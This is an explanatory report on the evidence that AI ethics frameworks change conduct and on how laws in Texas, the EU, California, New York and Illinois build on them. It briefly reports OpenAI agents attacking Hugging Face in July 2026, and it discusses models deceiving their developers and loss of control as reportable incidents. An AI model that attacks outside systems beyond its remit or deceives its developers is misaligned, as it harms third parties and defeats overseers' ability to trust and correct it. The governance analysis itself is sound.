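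A quarter of respondents said their responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. The incident figures in the same survey don't obviously support that claim. The share of organisations reporting an incident stayed at 8 per cent, and among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. That rise could be chance, since 8 per cent of the sample is only about 40 organisations, or it could reflect better record-keeping or wider use of AI. Self-reported improvement is therefore poor evidence that a policy worked.

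McKinsey rates each organisation's responsible AI practices on a four-level scale. Organisations that gave clear responsibility to a specialist role or to an audit and ethics team averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those with nobody clearly accountable. Appointing someone may improve practice, but the scale partly measures governance, so having a named owner might in itself raise an organisation's score. Wealthier companies can also afford both a specialist and better controls.

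### Why practitioners set guidance aside

Interviews help explain why policies stall. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on or around AI ethics at technology companies. Product launches took priority over ethics work. Companies rewarded measurable results, but ethical improvements often couldn't be measured. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. Many of these companies had published principles, but the ethics staff had too little power to make colleagues follow them.

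*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) reports a similar result from a survey of software developers. Of the 22 respondents who put deadlines first, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. Developers who put quality first reported significantly less interference. The groups are small and the developers were judging their own work, but the pattern suggests that a company's deadlines can keep developers from doing what its framework recommends.

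### The ACM experiment

Researchers can test more directly whether guidance changes decisions by giving it to some people and withholding it from others. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) did this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computing. The code is older and broader than the AI frameworks but, like them, is a published text meant to guide technical staff.

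The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. One randomly assigned group read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The other group read that the culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text.

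All participants then responded to 11 short dilemmas, most adapted from questions developers had posted online. The dilemmas covered topics such as collecting users' data, being honest with a customer and taking code home. For each, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. The result did not change when the researchers excluded the two students who had neither opened the code nor stayed on the page for at least 30 seconds.

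One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run more cleanly during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't. In this hypothetical case, seeing the code didn't make them less willing to commit even a fairly blatant abuse.

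### What the null result can support

The experiment is good evidence that showing developers a code of ethics has no large effect, but weaker evidence that codes have no effect at all. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would probably have missed a shift of 10 percentage points in responses to a single dilemma. The comparison group had also just read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general reminder. Developers who receive no reminder might behave worse than either group.

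Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. Some later papers are more negative about codes. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) uses the ACM experiment to support its argument that codes of conduct fail engineers in uncertain situations. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites it along with several other studies to argue that guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions. Both papers cite the ACM experiment, so treating them as separate evidence would count it twice.

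The students' answers to the Volkswagen dilemma suggest that teaching people about real cases might work better. None of the 19 students who mentioned the real scandal afterwards would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The difference was statistically significant, but nobody had assigned students at random to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. A company could still try the idea cheaply. The retailer, for example, could teach its engineers about the Air Canada chatbot along with the refund policy.

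An AI framework can also work in ways that the experiment didn't test. The ACM code had to change a developer's mind, whereas a limit built into software works even if the engineers forget the framework that recommended it. If the retailer builds a $50 limit into its refund system, for example, the agent can't exceed it. The null result therefore counts most against frameworks that a company only circulates to staff.

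### Guidance built into the task

Two smaller studies examined guidance that people used while working. Karen Boyd (2021) gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with ethical problems and asked them to think aloud as they worked with it. Some also received a datasheet, a document describing where the data came from and what it contained. Her paper, *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, reports that those engineers raised ethical issues earlier and more often.

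*Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) studied five student projects that had to use RESOLVEDD, a step-by-step method from business ethics for making ethical decisions. The students gave more thought to ethics and took more responsibility for it, even when they used the method only because the project required it.

Neither study is large, and people who notice a problem may still not fix it when a launch is due. The studies do suggest that a document is more likely to influence people if it addresses the specific work they are doing and they are required to use it. Impact assessments meet both conditions better than lists of principles do, but only if someone completes them before the decision is made.

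### Outcomes after certification

ISO/IEC 42001 is so new that researchers have had little time to compare companies before and after certification, but they have studied older management system standards. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities and found that those certified under ISO 14001, the environmental standard, reduced their pollution more than they would have without certification. They attribute part of this effect to the standard's outside audits, which Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, lacked in its early years.

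In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Kala Viswanathan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety standard. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others, and after certification they had about 20 per cent fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces. Customers who chose certified suppliers would therefore have got safer ones on average, partly because safer firms were more likely to apply.

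These results give some reason to hope that certification under ISO/IEC 42001 will improve conduct, but the effect will be harder to measure without records like those on emissions and injuries. The retailer could start by counting how many disputed refusals its staff overturn each month before and after it adopts a framework.

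## How legislators and regulators reuse the frameworks

Companies cite the EU AI Act more often than any voluntary framework, but legislators keep building voluntary frameworks into their laws, in four main ways. A law can shield a company that follows a named framework, presume that a company complies if it meets a standard, accept a code of practice as evidence of compliance, or require a company to write and follow its own framework.

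### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

Texas's 2025 AI law, *H.B. No. 149*, took effect in January 2026 and includes a safe harbour. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". The law does not name ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard would very probably qualify. A policy that one AI company wrote for itself is less likely to count as "recognized".

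Suppose the retailer's head of customer service reviews the refund agent's instructions and finds that an employee told the agent to refuse customers of one nationality. The retailer could use the defence if it had been following NIST's profile. If it had found the instruction through testing or a complaint, it could use the defence without following any framework.

The defence matters less than it might because most of the law's bans on private companies require intent, and an unequal effect on a protected group does not prove intent by itself. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties range from $10,000 for a curable violation that the company doesn't fix to $200,000 for an uncurable one, with daily penalties if the violation continues.

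The Texas law does not specify how many of the profile's more than 200 suggestions a company must adopt to comply "substantially". Because the law refers to the latest version of the profile, NIST can also change the Texas defence without a vote in Texas. If NIST dropped a subject from the profile under political pressure, a company could stop addressing that subject and keep the defence.

Colorado's 2024 AI act had a broader defence, which named both NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 and required the company to both find and fix the violation. Legislators postponed the act and then reconsidered its terms, so a company should check the current statute before paying for certification to use that defence.

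### Standards and codes under the EU AI Act

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, high-risk systems that meet harmonised standards "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the Act's requirements, as far as the standards cover them. A bank whose credit-scoring system met the standard on risk management would not have to prove separately that its risk management was adequate.

The presumption of conformity is mostly theoretical so far because the standards are late. Even after CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the presumption applies only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create the presumption.

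Under Article 55 of the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, but it means a signatory does not have to devise its own way to prove compliance. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard has to show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta chose this position when it refused to sign. The Commission must also take a developer's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

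### California's duty to write a framework and follow it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its own models. The state doesn't supply or approve the framework.

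Texas and the EU give companies a legal advantage for following a framework that someone else wrote, while California law requires companies to follow the frameworks they write themselves.

### From METR's proposal to state law

The idea behind SB 53 is only about two years older than the law. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that AI developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". Each policy would specify which capabilities the developer could handle safely with its existing protections, and when it would stop deploying or scaling up models until those protections improved. Anthropic published its first policy the same month, and OpenAI published a beta version of its own in December.

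Governments then turned the practice of a few companies into an expectation for the industry. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No regulator could punish a company for breaking these promises, and several companies published no framework.

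California first tried to enact a stronger law. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts. In July 2025, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would draw on that group's recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, less than three months after the final EU code appeared.

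| Stage | When must a developer stop? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, September 2023 | When its protections are inadequate for the model's capabilities | Nobody |
| Labs' own policies, from September 2023 | Varies; OpenAI's requires a halt at Critical | The company itself |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | When it cannot keep risk below its threshold | Nobody |
| EU Code, July 2025 | When the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria | The EU's AI Office, for signatories |
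| SB 53, September 2025 | Only if its own framework requires it | California's attorney general |

The duty to stop was central to METR's proposal, and it is weakest in SB 53. California's law requires a developer to describe how it considers risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but never forbids deployment. The veto of SB 1047 probably explains much of this, since Wiener needed a bill the governor would sign. SB 53 still improved on the Seoul promises in one respect, because a developer can now be sued for breaking its own rule.

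### What California can enforce

SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Besides following its framework, such a developer must:

- publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part;
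- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

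The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger or a violation.

These duties are much stricter about procedure than about substance. For example, a framework must describe how the company "approaches" the use of third parties. A developer might satisfy that requirement by writing "we rarely use outside evaluators, for these reasons". But a developer that wrote "outside evaluators will test every model before release" and then released a model without that testing would have broken the law.

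California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, with annual revenue of just over $500 million, that is about 0.2 per cent of revenue. Under the EU AI Act, the same company could be fined up to €15 million for breaching its duties as a developer of general-purpose models, and a bigger company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Penalties for several violations could add up in California, but a large developer would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the money.

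The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, covering only deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was reported hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. OpenAI would then have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived it in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. One of the year's most serious AI incidents may therefore have fallen outside the reporting duty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California will need to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

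### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, to meet these laws. It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. Most of its contents can be traced to their source.

| Part of the document | Origin |
|---|---|
| Threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | SB 53 |
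| Published reasons for material changes within 30 days | SB 53 |
| Four risk categories, including harmful manipulation | EU Code |
| Decision every six months on whether to update a model report | EU Code |
| Descriptions of dangerous cyber and biological capabilities | Preparedness Framework |
| Advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Preparedness Framework |
| Security programme | ISO 27001 and related standards, SOC 2 |

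OpenAI writes that NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 informed its approach, and also credits METR's proposal, but it doesn't link any of its procedures to a particular NIST outcome or ISO clause. This acknowledgement may be enough for SB 53, which only requires a developer to describe how it approaches the use of such standards. Security standards have a more definite role, since OpenAI holds ISO 27001 certification and undergoes SOC 2 audits.

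The legal threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that cost $2 billion would count as catastrophic under Californian law but fall well below OpenAI's threshold. The law therefore made the company consider smaller disasters than it had chosen to.

OpenAI's wording also differs slightly from the statute's. SB 53 counts "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", while OpenAI mentions only deaths. An accident that seriously injured 60 people but killed no one would meet the legal definition but not OpenAI's threshold. The omission probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI also says its document covers catastrophic risks as the Californian law defines them. But an employee using the document as a working guide could easily fail to count serious injuries.

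The new document takes its three cyber tiers almost word for word from the Preparedness Framework, with Tier 2 corresponding to High and Tier 3 to Critical. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it doesn't tie specific safeguards or a halt to either tier. OpenAI promises to take "appropriate" measures and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable.

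The EU code requires a tier above a model's current abilities. Astra has already reached Tier 3 for cyber, so OpenAI would need a fourth cyber tier to meet this requirement. OpenAI has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation and describes its approach there as exploratory.

### The incentive to promise less

A developer that is legally required to follow its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. If Anthropic's old testing deadline had been in an SB 53 framework, missing it by three days could in principle have cost the company up to $1 million. A lawyer reviewing such a promise today would probably suggest replacing the fixed deadline with a vaguer commitment, such as testing "periodically".

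OpenAI's document is an example of such caution. It states that OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts and estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable". The wording is firmer where a law is firmer, as on the 30-day deadline for explaining changes. OpenAI makes more specific promises in the Preparedness Framework, its best-known policy. Like Anthropic, however, it has designated a different document under SB 53, and a Californian court would read that one first.

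An early dispute shows why a company might leave specific safeguards out of its framework. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI had not applied the protections against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy. The accusation was possible because OpenAI had written down a fairly specific safeguard. The Frontier Governance Framework, published three months later, does not contain that safeguard. There may be other reasons for the omission, since the new document is shorter and more general throughout.

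The incentive has limits, because a company must cover all ten subjects and publish its reasons if it materially weakens the text. It doesn't need permission to make the change, though, and the public may not see it for 30 days. Policies outside the designated framework also carry legal risk, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. For example, the attorney general could still have a case against OpenAI if it claimed to follow a safeguard in the Preparedness Framework and knew that it did not.

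It is too early to conclude that SB 53 has led companies to weaken their promises. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it cited competitors as the reason. A legislature could reduce the incentive to weaken promises by setting minimum safeguards itself, so that a company would not lower its obligations by writing a vaguer framework. So far, states have concentrated on checking whether companies follow their own frameworks.

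### Audits in Illinois and New York

California Governor Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois followed it closely. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the same framework as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois laws differ mainly on outside audits.

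| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

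New York's RAISE Act also required audits when legislators introduced it, but the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, does not. The final version also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed an annual audit among the Act's duties in December, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier amendment had removed it.

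New York relies on a regulator instead. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will enforce the law, issue regulations and charge developers fees to fund its work. If well staffed, the office could ask harder questions than an auditor the developer hired. But the office could also do very little, because the statute doesn't require it to inspect each company every year.

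The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied, where it fell short, and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

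The law firm Akerman described SB 315, shortly before Governor JB Pritzker signed it, as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. It noted that California and New York had no clear mechanism for verifying that a company follows its own framework. That is a substantial gap to fill, but the Illinois audit has gaps of its own:

- The auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements, including the duty to follow the framework, but not whether the framework is any good. A company with vague promises would pass more easily than one with precise promises.
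- The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the work, as companies do with financial audits.
- It can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises. This is understandable for model weights and less so for minutes of a safety committee.
- The state is entitled to a redacted report, so officials may have to judge the findings without some of the evidence.

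An audit could give companies more reason to promise less, since it makes a broken promise more likely to be discovered. The required assessment of internal controls partly offsets this, because an auditor could report that nobody senior was responsible for safety even if the framework had never promised that somebody would be.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that establish a framework for independent AI audits and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws set standards for auditors but don't require frontier developers to hire one every year. The registry could still help developers find qualified auditors to comply with Illinois's rule.

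### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments to legal requirements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the meeting as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight.

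Some of the companies already had much of this in place. OpenAI has a board safety committee, and Anthropic's policy provides for external review in some circumstances. The accord could still matter to a signatory with weaker arrangements. But companies scored just over 50 per cent on average on the White House's 2023 commitments, so expectations should be modest.

State law may give the accord some force that it lacks on its own. If a developer publicly claimed that an external auditor had examined its management of catastrophic risk when none had, California could treat the claim as materially misleading. A developer that signed the accord and said nothing more about it would face less legal risk.

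### OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law

OpenAI had proposed something more binding in June. Its legislative blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, came out on 2 June 2026, five days after the Frontier Governance Framework. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published an annotated version that asks what Congress would need to do to make the plan work. OpenAI wants Congress to:

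- turn the main provisions of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law, then override the states' own laws;
- strengthen NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would evaluate the most capable models before release;
- prepare the country for AI-related dangers through policies on computing, biological defence and cybersecurity.

The institute objects mainly to the timing. Congress could override state laws in a single vote, while the evaluation methods and qualified assessors that the federal system needs would take years to develop. If Congress overrode the state laws first, the state duties would disappear before the federal ones worked. This seems the most serious of the institute's criticisms, and Congress could address it by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement is ready.

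According to the annotations, OpenAI also attaches several duties to "severe risk" without defining it, and would leave CAISI to develop some of the missing measurements with the companies it measures. Definitions can take years even when everyone agrees they are needed. The institute notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

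OpenAI's proposal would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory but would not let CAISI block a release. A developer could also go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so understaffing at the agency would not hold up releases. The remaining pressure on developers would come from liability for severe harm. OpenAI supports this liability without a blanket safe harbour, but covers it in a single principle. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could stop or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

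A single federal law would benefit OpenAI and other developers, because they would no longer have to follow three state laws with different deadlines. It might also benefit the public if the federal duties were at least as strict as the states'. California already lets its Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. Illinois will accept compliance with such a rule only if the rule also requires equivalent audits.

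### Borrowed practice or rules that companies wrote for themselves?

Legislators probably borrowed a practice that companies had already tried. SB 53's findings state that major developers had voluntarily made frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all were reporting enough. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed, so it makes sense to begin with a law that produces evidence.

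Companies also did not simply dictate the law. METR, a non-profit, developed the original idea. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists three advocacy groups as the official sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The law's deadlines for reporting incidents and its protection for whistleblowers also go beyond what companies had generally promised.

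Critics of SB 53 can point to Winshell's (2025) report, in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, giving up provisions on safety and liability. They can also point out that companies still choose their own thresholds and safeguards, without needing official approval. Contributors to the Carnegie report also now work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the Californian office that receives incident reports. Such moves are hard to avoid in a field this small, and they do not show that anyone acted corruptly.

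Both accounts are partly right, because they describe different parts of the law. Legislators decided which subjects a framework must cover, what the public learns and who can sue, but they left companies to decide how much danger is too much. Calling the companies' part "tested practice" is too generous, since SaferAI's median score for company frameworks was 18 per cent and nobody has shown that publishing a framework prevents accidents. "Writing their own rules" is accurate about the thresholds but leaves out the new penalties for lying about them. That criticism will get stronger if the states keep collecting evidence and never set minimum safeguards.

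### Enforcement so far

The EU has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. The AI Office can ask a developer for documents, evaluate a model, and demand safeguards or the model's withdrawal. An information request is the natural first step, and a developer that gives false or incomplete information in response can be fined for that alone. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these powers yet, but the AI Office may have sent requests that are not public, since they can stay private for months.

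The EU's rules for high-risk systems are further from enforcement. The Digital Omnibus delayed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, partly because the harmonised standards were not ready. The law relies on outside drafters for its details, so a technical committee's delay helped postpone legal protection for job applicants and borrowers by more than a year. Companies that had prepared for the original August 2026 deadline gained, at most, better procedures from being early.

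California's attorney general does not appear to have sued anyone under SB 53 in the law's first ten months. The office doesn't usually discuss investigations, so the Midas Project's complaint may or may not have led to one. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their frontier laws until 2027, and a federal challenge could come first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the California and New York laws could conflict with the president's order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Developers still have to comply with SB 53, because the order does not itself repeal state laws and only Congress or a court could remove the duties they impose.

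From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on what whistleblowers have disclosed. Both reports will be anonymised and combine cases. If the office's first report lists no incidents for 2026, the narrow definition of a critical safety incident will be a more likely explanation than an absence of serious problems.
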